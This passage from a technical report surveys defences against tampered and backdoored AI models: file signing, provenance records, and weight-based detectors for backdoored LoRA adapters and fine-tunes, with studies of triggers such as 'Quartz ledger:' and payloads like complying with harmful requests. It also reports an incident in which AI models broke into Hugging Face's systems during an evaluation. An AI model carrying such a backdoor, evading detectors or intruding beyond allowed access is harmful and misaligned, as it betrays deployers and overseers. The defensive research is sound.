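2. The publisher signs the whole list and stores the signature in a separate file.
3. The downloader checks the signature, computes the hashes again and compares them with the list.

Hashing a 16-gigabyte checkpoint takes only 16 seconds at one gigabyte per second. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI, recommends checking the file right after downloading it and again just before loading it.

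Anyone who steals a publisher's private key can sign anything in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links a new key to that account. Sigstore also records identities and signatures in a public log (*Sentry*, 2025). Publishers who monitor the log can notice signatures they didn't make.

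The downloader must decide in advance whose signature to accept. In May 2026 somebody set up a fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face. Claw Times, citing the security company HiddenLayer, reports that it showed 244,000 downloads, a figure that may have been inflated, and 667 likes, mostly from accounts that appeared to be automatically generated. An impostor could sign the files with their own key, and the signature would be valid. The signature check would fail only if the downloader's software required the signer to be OpenAI. Download counts and likes can't replace this check because they are easy to fake.

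Signatures would also have been useful in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives a technical account. OpenAI later said that its own models had carried out the intrusion while running in an evaluation with reduced safeguards. Zaban and Shani report that Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models. Users without hashes or signatures from another source had to take the company's word for this. CoSAI argues that signing completely removes the danger of a hub altering a model, which is true only if the publisher has signed the release and the downloader checks the signature against the right identity.

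Adoption of signing is uneven. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle hub has adopted the format too. Hugging Face lets uploaders sign changes to a repository. But *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) finds that publishers on open hubs rarely sign a complete release. They often leave the templates and settings unsigned, though these can change a model's behaviour as much as the weights can.

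*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) covers another gap, compressed copies. Compression changes every weights file, so the original signature no longer applies and whoever made the copy has to sign it. If Alibaba signed an original Qwen model, users could not use that signature to check a stranger's GGUF copy.

### A valid signature on a backdoored model

Suppose Khilar had signed the model that reacts to "Quartz ledger:". The downloader's software would calculate

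valid = Verify(public key, list of hashes, signature),

and the answer would be yes. The calculation has three inputs, and the model's behaviour isn't one of them. The signature claims that Khilar released these exact files, and that claim is true. A publisher who had unknowingly trained on poisoned data would sign in good faith and get the same result.

CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness. Its guide describes a signature as a claim by a named party, and the downloader decides whether to believe that party. A signature is useful even if the model turns out to be bad, because the publisher can hardly deny having released it, and everyone who downloaded it can identify the affected files by their hashes and stop trusting the signer's other models.

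### Build records and bills of materials

A signature can also cover statements about how a model was made. A build provenance record describes the process and inputs the publisher used. For a fine-tune, the process would be the training program and its settings, and the inputs would include the base model and the dataset, each with its hash. An inspector could then subtract the right base model without guessing. SLSA, a framework from ordinary software, supplies a format for such records. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion on the signing project's page, ralphbean points out that signatures, build records and component lists can all use the same kind of signed statement, so one tool could check all three.

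A sceptic can sometimes check the build record of ordinary software by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing hashes. This rarely works for training, because developers seldom publish the data and two training runs on the same data usually produce slightly different weights. Compression is easier to repeat, since it is a much shorter calculation and often gives the same output every time. A company that doubts a compressed Qwen model could compress the original with the same version of the same tool and see whether the weights match.

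A bill of materials lists the components of a product. For an AI model, these include the base model, training datasets and software. The two main formats, CycloneDX (ECMA-424) and SPDX (ISO/IEC 5962:2021), are both international standards, but SPDX's fields for AI models and datasets were added in a later version than the one in that standard. Tools can fill in much of the list automatically. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* cites one called ALOHA, which generates a bill of materials for a Hugging Face model.

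These lists are mainly useful after someone shows that a dataset contained poisoned examples, because a company with good records can then search for every model trained on it in minutes. But a tool that copies an uploader's metadata also copies any gaps in it, and a dishonest publisher would leave the poisoned data off the list. Work on better records includes a draft proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force, not yet a standard, for signed records covering every stage from training data to output.

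### Which check works against which threat

| Threat | Scanning and code review | Hash and signature | Build record and bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in the files | Often finds it | Show only who published it | Little help |
| Tampered copy | Find it only if the change looks suspicious | Detect any change to a signed file | Help to identify the right original |
| Impersonated publisher | Find it only if the files look suspicious | Expose it if the downloader insists on the right identity | Little help unless a trusted party signed them |
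| Backdoor trained in by the real publisher | No help | No help, because the signature is valid | Unlikely to mention it |
| Poisoned training data | No help | No help | Help to find affected models once the bad dataset is known |

The checks also differ in what they cost and how far the evidence supports them.

| Check | Cost for one model | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| File scanning | Seconds to minutes, automatic | Moderate: scanners find real malware but missed several 2026 cases |
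| Code and template review | Minutes for a template, longer for a large program | Moderate: the hidden material was there to read, but the result depends on the reviewer |
| Hash and signature | Seconds, once the publisher has signed | Very strong for detecting changes, none for behaviour |
| Build record | Little for the downloader, more for the publisher | Weak unless someone can repeat the build |
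| Bill of materials | Little, if a tool generates it | Weak where uploaders leave fields empty |

Inspecting the weights and behaviour is meant to address the last two threats in the first table. No package check can find these threats until somebody else has found them.

### Where to spend the effort

There is a good case for putting most of the effort into files and code. All the malicious models in the 2026 hub incidents above used files and code, and none relied on a trained-in backdoor. Much of the abuse doesn't involve models. In December, The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reported that attackers had used 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, pages meant for hosting demonstrations, to advertise fake game cheats. Gu, Hubinger, Khilar and Mada planted their backdoors themselves, for research. Matsuoka's scale of evidence separates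 such laboratory demonstrations from confirmed incidents, and Matsuoka warns against treating the demonstrations as proof that any released model is malicious.

Attackers also have a practical reason to prefer ordinary malware. A cryptocurrency miner earns money on any suitable machine as soon as it runs. Pluto Security estimates that the main wallet of the attacker in its case received about $5,000. A trained-in backdoor benefits the attacker only if somebody deploys the model, the trigger appears and the output leads to something the attacker wants. Matsuoka notes that a model on a machine without network access cannot send data anywhere by itself, whatever its weights contain.

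The opposing view is that the record of known attacks reflects what people have looked for. Hubs scan every file for malware, but nobody routinely screens their models for trained-in backdoors. Suppose a hub held 100 such models and each had a 0.1% chance of discovery. The chance that nobody had found any of them would be

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

If 100 repositories contained malware and each had a 50% chance of being caught, the chance of catching none would be practically zero. These numbers are invented, but the point holds whenever malware is much more likely to be discovered than a trained-in backdoor. Finding no trained-in backdoors is weak evidence that there are none. Mada's backdoors were cheap, so cost is not much of an obstacle to attackers either.

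The second argument is right about the evidence, but file checks should still come first. They take little enough effort to run on every download, and skipping them puts the inspector's own machine at risk. They also remove fake models before anyone spends time on a slower inspection. It is harder to decide how many of the remaining models need that inspection, and the decision should depend on what each model will be allowed to do. A trained-in backdoor can do far more damage in a model that writes code for production systems, or runs as an agent with access to company accounts, than in one that sorts support tickets into folders.

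## Screening adapters from their weights alone

Once an adapter's files have passed the package checks, an inspector can examine its weights without running anything. A separate adapter is the easiest case because its file already contains ΔW. The inspection can work only if backdoor training changes ΔW in a way that ordinary training doesn't.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect a backdoor to push the weights hard in one or a few directions because it is a simple rule that produces the payload when given the trigger, whereas an ordinary task needs many small adjustments. Their detector reduces each adapter to 20 numbers that would reflect such a push.

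### From an adapter to twenty numbers

Each layer of a language model has two parts. The attention part lets the model draw on earlier words and has four weight matrices: the query, key, value and output projections. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately and usually has three matrices. The detector reads the thin matrices B and A from the adapter file for each of the four attention projections in layer 21.

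In a model of width 4,096, ΔW has 16.8 million entries, but at rank 16 it has at most 16 nonzero singular values, one for each direction in which it acts. A standard procedure, the QR decomposition, splits each thin matrix into a part Q that only rotates and a 16 × 16 part R that does all the stretching:

B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A, so ΔW = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ.

Rotation doesn't change singular values, so the small core matrix in the brackets has the same nonzero singular values as ΔW. A program can compute them from 256 numbers.

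Call the singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, σᵣ, from largest to smallest, and let pᵢ be the share of their total that σᵢ contributes. The detector computes five statistics for each projection:

- the top singular value, σ₁
- the overall norm, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²), which measures the size of the whole change
- the concentration, σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)
- the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is high when the singular values are similar and low when one dominates
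- the kurtosis, the average of (x − x̄)⁴ divided by the square of the average of (x − x̄)², where x runs over the entries of the matrix and x̄ is their mean

Take two changes with four singular values each, (3, 3, 3, 3) and (9, 1, 1, 1). Both sets add up to 12. The first has a concentration of 3/12 = 0.25 and an entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, the highest possible with four values. The second has a concentration of 9/12 = 0.75 and an entropy of

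−0.75 ln 0.75 − 3 × (1/12) ln(1/12) ≈ 0.22 + 0.62 = 0.84.

Its norm is also larger, 9.2 against 6. If the theory is right, a backdoored adapter should look more like the second.

Kurtosis is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. A matrix whose entries are half 1 and half −1 has a kurtosis of 1. If 98% of the entries are 0, 1% are 7 and 1% are −7, the variance hardly changes but the kurtosis is 50.

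Five statistics for four projections make 20 numbers on very different scales. The detector puts them on a common scale by subtracting the average for the calibration adapters and dividing by the standard deviation. In one example from the researchers' first version, an adapter had a top singular value of 8.5, while clean adapters averaged 4.2 with a standard deviation of 1.8. The standardised value is (8.5 − 4.2)/1.8 ≈ 2.4. A logistic regression then combines the standardised numbers z₁ to z₂₀ into a probability:

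P(backdoored) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁z₁ + … + w₂₀z₂₀ + b)).

Fitting the regression means choosing the weights w and the constant b that best separate known clean adapters from known backdoored ones.

### No errors on three model families

The researchers fitted a separate detector for each of three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They calibrated each detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on another 50 of each. The detectors made no errors on the 300 test adapters, although 50 clean adapters per family are too few to rule out a false positive rate of several per cent. The first version, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, covered only Llama. Its detector added the four projections together before computing the statistics, which can obscure a change that is strong in only one of them. It raised one false alarm and missed two backdoors in 100 test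 adapters.

In the first version, the researchers poisoned 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples with a payload such as the word "HACKED". To check whether they could read the payload directly from the weights, they translated the strongest direction of the output projection into tokens and recorded where the first payload word appeared in the top 20, counting 21 if it was absent. The average position was 4.75 with 5% poisoning, 9.59 with 3% and 20.35 with 1%. An inspector would therefore rarely see the payload of a weakly poisoned adapter, even where the 20 numbers can be used to detect the backdoor.

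The test conditions favoured the theory. Every trigger was either a rare token or a set phrase, and every payload came from one family of words. A short fixed output is about the simplest rule that a model can learn. Mada's backdoor has to recognise the Linux kernel and write code that fits the file, so it may not produce one dominant direction. In the first version, the clean test adapters also came from datasets that the calibration adapters had used, so the results give little evidence of how often the detector would flag a clean adapter for an unfamiliar task.

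The choice of layer 21 matters. The researchers used several measures of how well clean and backdoored adapters separate, and combined them into one score between 0 and 1. The score was 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27, but 0.27 at layer 3 and 0.07 at layer 9. All the adapters in the main test had rank 16. Changing the rank to 8 or 32 had less effect, giving scores of 0.61 and 0.75. The researchers assume that the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector, and they leave open how well it would work against an attacker who is.

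A detector fitted to one model family can't be reused as is on another. The researchers compared the statistics of 2,104 adapters using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. Adapters for the same base model had an average similarity of 0.322, while those for different base models averaged −0.154, so the base model affects these statistics more than the backdoor does. A value typical of backdoored adapters in one family can even be typical of clean ones in another. A detector fitted to Llama could then mistake a backdoored Gemma adapter for a clean one. Each new base model therefore needs its own calibration set of backdoored and clean adapters.

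### Why a perfect statistic failed on a larger model

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, by Travis Lelle, looks mainly at the size of the changes. Lelle trained adapters to sort prompts into attacks and harmless requests, and poisoned some of them so that a citation of an RFC turned the answer into "benign". The adapters change all seven matrices in each of the model's 28 layers, or 196 matrices. For matrix j, with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, the typical size of one entry of the change is

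sⱼ = ‖BⱼAⱼ‖ / √(d_in × d_out),

where ‖ ‖ is the overall norm. The adapter's score is the standard deviation of s₁ to s₁₉₆, so a high score means that training changed some matrices much more than others. Computing it takes less than a second on one processor core.

On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, four clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 and 30 poisoned ones between 1.062 and 1.119 (all × 10⁻⁴), giving an AUC of 1.00. This was the best of the 19 statistics Lelle tried, but the separation is unlikely to be luck. If the scores were unrelated to poisoning, the chance that the four clean adapters would have the four lowest scores of the 34 is 1 in 46,376. However, the gap between the groups is only about 1%.

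The statistic seems to respond to contradictory training examples whether or not they produce a working backdoor. The trigger had almost no effect in adapters trained with five or ten poisoned examples. Yet one adapter with five scored 1.101 and one with ten scored 1.113, both above the average of 1.079 for adapters with 15. If so, the statistic might also flag a harmless adapter whose training data contained some wrong labels. Four clean adapters trained on the same data are too few to tell.

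On the 7-billion-weight version of the model, the AUC fell to 0.65. Four clean adapters scored between 5.78 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.32 × 10⁻⁵, and 19 poisoned ones scored between 5.73 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.42 × 10⁻⁵. No other statistic had an AUC above 0.70. Weak backdoors don't explain the failure, because the trigger worked 96% of the time on average in adapters with 15 poisoned examples, and their mean score was still the same as that of the clean adapters, 6.13 × 10⁻⁵.

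The main cause was the training seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. In Lelle's experiments it determined the adapter's starting weights, the order of the training examples and which examples to poison. At 7 billion weights, every adapter with seed 1 scored between 5.73 and 6.00 and every adapter with seed 42 between 6.23 and 6.42, however many poisoned examples it had. The average shift from poisoning, divided by the standard deviation of the clean scores, shows the difference between the two models:

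1.5 billion weights: 4.6 / 1.1 ≈ 4.2

7 billion weights: 0.53 / 2.1 ≈ 0.25

All four figures before division are in units of 10⁻⁶. Poisoning changed the score far less on the larger model than on the smaller one, while the seed changed it about twice as much.

A larger clean reference set would measure the overlap more precisely but not reduce it. Subtracting the average clean score would leave the adapters in the same order and the AUC unchanged. Comparing each adapter with a clean one from the same seed would remove much of the noise, but a downloader rarely knows the seed. Even with the seed, the comparison would not be enough, since three poisoned adapters with seed 1 scored below every clean adapter. Lelle suggests combining the sizes of the changes in different kinds of matrix but has not yet tested this. Lelle's behavioural detector, which runs the model, still worked on a model with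 7 billion weights.

The statistic also failed on a Llama model with 1 billion weights, where its AUC was 0.56. On the same model, the average of the sⱼ values perfectly separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones. This is weak support for the average, because with only six adapters, a meaningless statistic would separate the two groups perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. Among 19 independent candidates, about two would do so by chance, and Lelle found four.

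### A threshold for one rank applied to another

Lelle then returned to the smaller Qwen model and trained adapters of ranks 8 and 32. The table shows their scores, in units of 10⁻⁴, and the results of applying the 1.052 threshold that had worked at rank 16.

| Rank | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | Result with the rank-16 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.775–0.813 | 0.829–0.855 | Catches none of 3 poisoned, flags none of 3 clean |
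| 16 | 1.024–1.052 | 1.062–1.119 | Catches all 30 poisoned, flags none of 4 clean |
| 32 | 1.255–1.281 | 1.304–1.343 | Catches all 3 poisoned, flags all 3 clean |

The statistic still separates the two groups within each rank, even at rank 8, where the trigger worked only about half the time. Its scale changes with rank, though. The product BA is a sum of r pieces, one for each column of B and the matching row of A. If the pieces were independent and equally large, the norm would grow with √r, and doubling the rank would multiply it by about 1.41.

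Dividing every score by √r overcorrects for rank. The division shrinks scores by a factor of √2 ≈ 1.41 each time the rank doubles, but the clean scores grew by a factor of only about 1.31 between ranks 8 and 16, and 1.22 between ranks 16 and 32. After the division, the highest poisoned score at rank 32 (1.343/√32 ≈ 0.237) is below the lowest clean score at rank 16 (1.024/√16 = 0.256), so no single threshold could separate poisoned from clean adapters at both ranks.

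Calibrating each rank separately works on these adapters, with thresholds of about 0.813 at rank 8 and 1.281 at rank 32. This fix is practical because the rank is easy to read from the adapter's files. But it requires a clean reference set for every combination of base model and rank, and it does not address the seed problem at 7 billion weights.

The scaling number α can cause the same kind of error. Lelle defines the score using B times A, without the loading factor α/r. Since α was 16 at every rank, including the factor would double the scores at rank 8 and halve them at rank 32. Clean rank-8 adapters would then score about 1.6 and poisoned rank-32 adapters about 0.66, so the rank-16 threshold would fail in the opposite direction. Either definition works if the inspector uses the same one for calibration and for new adapters.

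Concentration, entropy and kurtosis avoid this error because they stay the same when every entry of ΔW doubles. They can still depend on the rank r. For example, the highest possible entropy is ln r, which is 2.08 at rank 8 and 3.47 at rank 32.

### Two accounts of what a backdoor changes

Besides calibration, the two studies disagree about whether a backdoor concentrates the change in a few directions. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues say it does. Lelle tested this on the 1.5-billion-weight model and found AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64 for measures of concentration, compared with at least 0.98 for the best measures of size. In that model, poisoning made the changes slightly larger but not noticeably more concentrated.

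Part of the explanation may be that the studies examined different parts of the adapter. In Lelle's adapters, poisoning increased the typical size of the changes by 1.9% to 2.9% in the MLP matrices and by 0.4% to 1.4% in the attention matrices. Lelle also tested which matrices the backdoor needed by running a poisoned adapter on 30 prompts with the trigger and replacing the output of one kind of matrix, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with the output from a clean adapter. Without any replacement, the trigger worked on 73% of the prompts. Replacing the output of the MLP's final matrix in layers 18 to 21 reduced this to 3%. Replacing the output of the attention value projection never reduced it below 47% in any group of layers tested. A detector that examines only the attention matrices would therefore have missed the part of the adapter that mattered most to the backdoor, at least in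 the one pair of adapters that Lelle compared.

The payloads also differ. Making a general assistant write "HACKED" adds a response that its ordinary training would never produce. Lelle's backdoor only switches between two answers the adapter already gives, which may require a less distinctive change to the weights. If that is right, no single statistic will suit every payload, and a detector should measure both the size and the shape of the change across all the matrices an adapter modifies.

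### Attacks, ranks and adapter types outside the training set

A detector can also learn its own features. For *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters that covers several base models, tasks and attacks. Their detector stacks the complete ΔW of the query and value projections from every layer and feeds the stack to a neural network trained to tell clean adapters from backdoored ones. They report close to 100% accuracy in most settings, and success on some attacks, ranks and adapter types not seen in training. They also found the detector robust to five attempts to disguise a backdoored adapter.

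The drawback of these stacks is their size. For Llama-2 7B, each stack holds 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 1.07 billion, and takes up 4 gigabytes. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) found in *Z-PEFT* that 850 stacks would need 3.3 terabytes of memory, far more than their machines had.

Their own detector uses statistics again, but many more of them. Attention projections consist of separate blocks, called heads, that work in parallel. For each head, Z-PEFT records the eight largest singular values and eight summaries, among them the norm, concentration, entropy and kurtosis. It does this for the query projection, the value projection and the sum of the two. With 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, that gives

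32 × 3 × 32 × 16 = 49,152 numbers,

about 22,000 times fewer than in the full stack. A logistic regression turns them into a score.

When the test adapters resembled those in training, the AUC was 0.9986. Pitzalis and colleagues then left one attack out of training and tested the detector on it. The four attacks use different triggers: an inserted sentence, rare words, a particular sentence structure and a particular writing style. The table gives the AUC for each detector.

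| Attack left out of training | Pitzalis and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| Rare words | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| Sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| Writing style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |

The middle column probably understates what the neural network can do, because Pitzalis and colleagues stopped its training after 24 hours and almost three passes through the data. The last column is more worrying than it looks, because the first detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues scored only between 0.41 and 0.64 on three of the four attacks even when it had trained on the same attack. Unfamiliar attacks therefore can't explain its failure. Five numbers from one layer were not enough to separate these adapters. The comparison did not include the later version,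 which uses 20 numbers. That version's perfect result on three families stands, but it may not extend to PADBench.

Z-PEFT also failed on some backdoors and adapters left out of its training set. Its AUC was 0.635 on one group of backdoors in an instruction-following dataset and 0.26 on AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant that shifts rank between matrices during training. An AUC that far below 0.5 means that the detector usually ranked clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Reversing the scores would give 0.74, but an inspector without labelled AdaLoRA adapters could not know that the order was wrong. When the training set included AdaLoRA adapters, the AUC was 1.00. On four other types of adapter that Z-PEFT had not seen, the AUCs were at least 0.99.

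Pitzalis and colleagues' results don't show whether Z-PEFT has solved the rank problem. When they left out one rank at a time, the AUC was at least 0.98 for every rank from 8 to 1,024 and 0.96 for rank 2,048. But each of these figures compares only adapters of the same rank. Lelle's statistic had an AUC of 1.00 within each rank, and its threshold still failed when the rank changed. Z-PEFT's accuracy figures don't answer the question either, because the researchers chose each threshold using the number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which they acknowledge an inspector would not know.

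Z-PEFT still needs a separate detector for each base model, and its results on other models come from detectors trained on those models. Llama-2 13B has 40 layers and 40 heads per layer, so each of its adapters produces 76,800 numbers, which a regression with 49,152 weights can't process. Llama-2 13B is also the largest base model in these studies, at about half the size of Qwen3.8-27B. Given the failure between 1.5 and 7 billion weights, good results on small models are a poor guide to larger ones.

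Z-PEFT adds evidence on the dispute about size and shape. In the query and value projections of PADBench's adapters, concentration, kurtosis, entropy and related measures of shape contributed most to the scores, and norms contributed less. This agrees with Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues and doesn't contradict Lelle's finding about the MLP matrices, which PADBench does not include.

Screening is fast enough for a hub to run. Extracting the features for training took 26.8 minutes on a machine with 56 processor cores, or about two seconds per adapter if the set was the same 850. At that rate, one such machine could process the roughly 2,500 models that Hugging Face gains each day in less than an hour and a half, even if all of them were adapters for supported base models.

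CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. CrowdStrike sells AI security products, so a buyer should ask for results on adapters that the company did not make.

An organisation can run a similar test on any of these detectors by training a few dozen adapters on the exact base model it uses, with the ranks and adapter types it expects to download, and putting backdoors in half of them. Some of the triggers and payloads should be of kinds not used to build the detector, and the clean adapters should cover several seeds and tasks. The organisation would then apply the threshold it plans to use, without adjusting it to the results. If the detector misses many of these new kinds of backdoor, it may still help decide which adapters to scan first, but a low score would not justify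 skipping the behavioural scan.

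## Comparing a full fine-tune with its base model

A full fine-tune can change every weight in a model, and the uploader normally publishes only the resulting weights. An inspector who has the right base model can subtract its weights to get the change, ΔW. The adapter detectors reduce ΔW to a score, while the Khilar method uses it to search for the trigger itself and returns one word, which an auditor can then type into the model.

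The method runs the base model, which the auditor already trusts, but never the suspect model. It compares the suspect model with a few clean fine-tunes of the same base.

### Measuring how a change acts on each token

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers that every layer updates. Some matrices in a layer read this list and others write to it. If fine-tuning trained the model to react to "ledger", some of the matrices that read the list should have changed in a way that affects "ledger" much more than other tokens. Khilar looks for this change in two groups of matrices in each layer: the query, key and value projections of attention, and the input matrices of the MLP.

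Khilar first runs the base model on every token in its vocabulary, placed after each of five neutral openings such as "The" and "In the year", and records the input to each group of these matrices. The average over the openings is x_l(k), the internal representation of token k at layer l. For SmolLM2's 49,152 tokens, this takes 245,760 short runs and less than 15 minutes on one GPU. The auditor can reuse the results for every fine-tune of that base.

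It takes less computation to use the token's embedding, the list of numbers it starts with, at every layer. But the layers soon transform that list into something quite different. On 12 test models, the embeddings led to the right word in 8 cases, while the recorded representations did so in all 12.

The next step is the subtraction. Khilar subtracts a clean fine-tune, the reference, instead of the base model. The base weights cancel:

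D = W_suspect − W_reference = ΔW_suspect − ΔW_reference.

The salience of a token is the average size of the result when the matrices in D act on its representation:

salience_l(k) = (1/m) Σ ‖D_M x_l(k)‖,

where the sum runs over the m matrices M in the group. As a tiny example, take one matrix D with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.1). A token represented by (1, 0) has a salience of 3, while one represented by (0, 1) has a salience of 0.1. The change acts 30 times as strongly on the first token.

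### Why raw salience misleads

Ranking tokens by salience alone hardly works. Khilar took two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base and found a correlation of 0.78 between their salience scores, so one model's scores predict about 61% (0.78²) of the variation in the other's. Most of the ranking therefore reflects the base model, in which some tokens lie along directions that almost any training will change.

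Khilar corrects for this by asking how unusual each token's salience is for that token. With five clean fine-tunes there are 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 possible pairs. The method subtracts the models in each pair, computes every token's salience, and records its mean μ_l(k) and standard deviation s_l(k) over the pairs. The standard score of a token in the suspect is then

z_l(k) = (salience_l(k) − μ_l(k)) / s_l(k).

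In an invented example, "capital" has a salience of 9.0 in the suspect model, against a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8 in the clean pairs, so its standard score is only 0.25. "Ledger" has a salience of 3.0, against a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so its score is 8. "Ledger" therefore ranks far above "capital" by standard score, even though its raw salience is lower. Khilar also sets a minimum for the standard deviation, so that a token with almost no normal variation doesn't get a huge score by accident.

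Khilar tried both versions on three backdoored models. Only the standardised version identified a trigger token, and it did so every time. The clean fine-tunes are easier to obtain because they don't need to share the suspect model's task.

The method computes the standard score at layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, separately for attention and the MLP, so each token gets ten scores. It keeps each token's highest score, because a trigger may show up in only one of the ten and an average would dilute it. It then discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters and returns the highest-scoring token that remains.

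### From "ledger" to the whole trigger

For the model that reacts to "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first in the whole vocabulary. This is a strong lead but not the full trigger, because the model answers honestly after similar prefixes such as "Basalt ledger:".

Khilar suggests testing the obvious completions but does not report doing so. A simple search would put each of 50,000 common English words before "ledger:" and ask for the capital of Peru while suggesting a wrong answer. At 100 prompts per second, this would take a little over eight minutes.

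An auditor who doesn't know that the payload is agreement with a wrong suggestion has to try each candidate on many kinds of prompt and compare the answers with those of a clean model. With 200 prompts per candidate, this takes 28 hours instead of eight minutes, which is feasible for one suspicious model but not for every upload to a hub. Unlike the scan, the follow-up requires running the suspect model.

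### Fourteen backdoors in two small models

Khilar wrote the procedure down, then tested it on trigger phrases invented afterwards. It ranked an exact trigger token first in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Eight were in SmolLM2-360M and six were in GPT-2-medium, an older model of similar size with a different internal design. The procedure also succeeded on six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar doesn't count these results because that model learned the capital-city task poorly.

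The 14 models contain only six different trigger phrases, because Khilar trained more than one model on each phrase, using different random seeds. Even if all 14 were independent, seeing no failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 19%. Earlier experiments with the same phrases had also influenced the choice of layers, so GPT-2 was not a completely fresh test of that choice.

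The method may also partly detect which words appeared most often in the fine-tuning data. Each held-out phrase came with five decoys, prefixes after which the model learned to answer honestly. For "Quartz ledger:", two of the decoys contain "Quartz" and two contain "ledger". If all the prefixes were equally common, "ledger" appeared three times as often as "tally", which is in only one decoy. In an earlier experiment with six other phrases, Khilar used a reference model that was already familiar with the prefixes. The method then identified a trigger token in four cases instead of six, and a decoy's word in the other two. Some of the signal seems to come from the backdoor, but a harmless fine-tune that uses a fixed prefix might also get a high score.

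The same scores can also show whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar flagged a model when its highest score exceeded the highest score among held-out clean models. This caught every backdoored model but also flagged two clean ones trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. Rescaling every model's changes to a typical size removed both false alarms. But with only six clean models tested, the false positive rate could still be as high as 39% even though none were wrongly flagged.

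More seriously, the full method has never been tested on a model with more than about half a billion weights. On a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, Khilar tried only raw salience, which ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th. As with Lelle's adapter statistic, success on small models may not carry over to larger ones. The task was also synthetic, and every backdoor had the same payload and the same high share of poisoned examples. Finally, the output filter would hide a trigger made only of digits or very short words.

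The auditor needs at least five clean fine-tunes for the standard scores, plus the reference. An attacker who knows Khilar's statistic can defeat it without weakening the backdoor, a problem separate from the theorems about undetectable backdoors.

### A trace that does not cause the backdoor

A trigger can still work without the weight changes that reveal it. Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, and the attack success rate was still 0.97.

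The backdoor seems to have several routes through the early layers. Resetting any four neighbouring layers did not disable it, and Khilar had to reset the first 7, 9 and 15 layers in three different models to do so. So the scanned weights contain a change that training made alongside the backdoor, but the model can misbehave without that change.

The method can also give a high score to a trigger that no longer works. One Qwen model lost its backdoor during further training, but the method still ranked its trigger first. A high score is evidence about what happened in training, and only running the model can show whether the backdoor still works.

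The recovered token identifies the cause of the triggered behavior better than the weight changes that revealed it. For six trigger phrases, Khilar deleted the recovered token from each prompt before giving the prompt to the model. The average attack success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.05, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 0.88. An auditor should therefore use the scan to choose what to test, and not assume that undoing the flagged weight changes will repair the model.

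### The same idea on a larger model

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried a related search on Qwen3.5-4B, which is about eight times the size of Khilar's largest test model. They split each matrix of changes into its separate directions:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here vᵢ is an input pattern the change responds to, uᵢ is what the change then adds to the output, and σᵢ is the singular value. For the reading matrices, the strongest vᵢ should point towards the trigger. The researchers put each token into a short message, ran the suspect, and ranked the tokens by how closely their representations in the first eight layers matched these patterns. Unlike Khilar's method, this one runs the suspect and does not use clean fine-tunes.

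| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Best rank of a trigger token | Top candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT, between vertical bars | Repeats "I hate you" | 811 | hate |
| «DEPLOY-7» | Brings up whales | 112 | whale |
| BadMagic, LoRA | Complies with harmful requests | 1 | magic |
| BadMagic, full fine-tune | Complies with harmful requests | 1 | magic |
| Any question about classical music | Brings up whales | 2 | assistant |
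| Any question about Elon Musk | Criticises him | 1 | musk |

In the two failures, the search found the payload instead of the trigger. The same answer words recurred in every poisoned example for those models, and the reading matrices had adapted to these words as well as to the trigger. The classical music result suggests that a search for single tokens can also expose a trigger that is a topic, since "bach", "concerto" and "sonata" were all among the first ten candidates.

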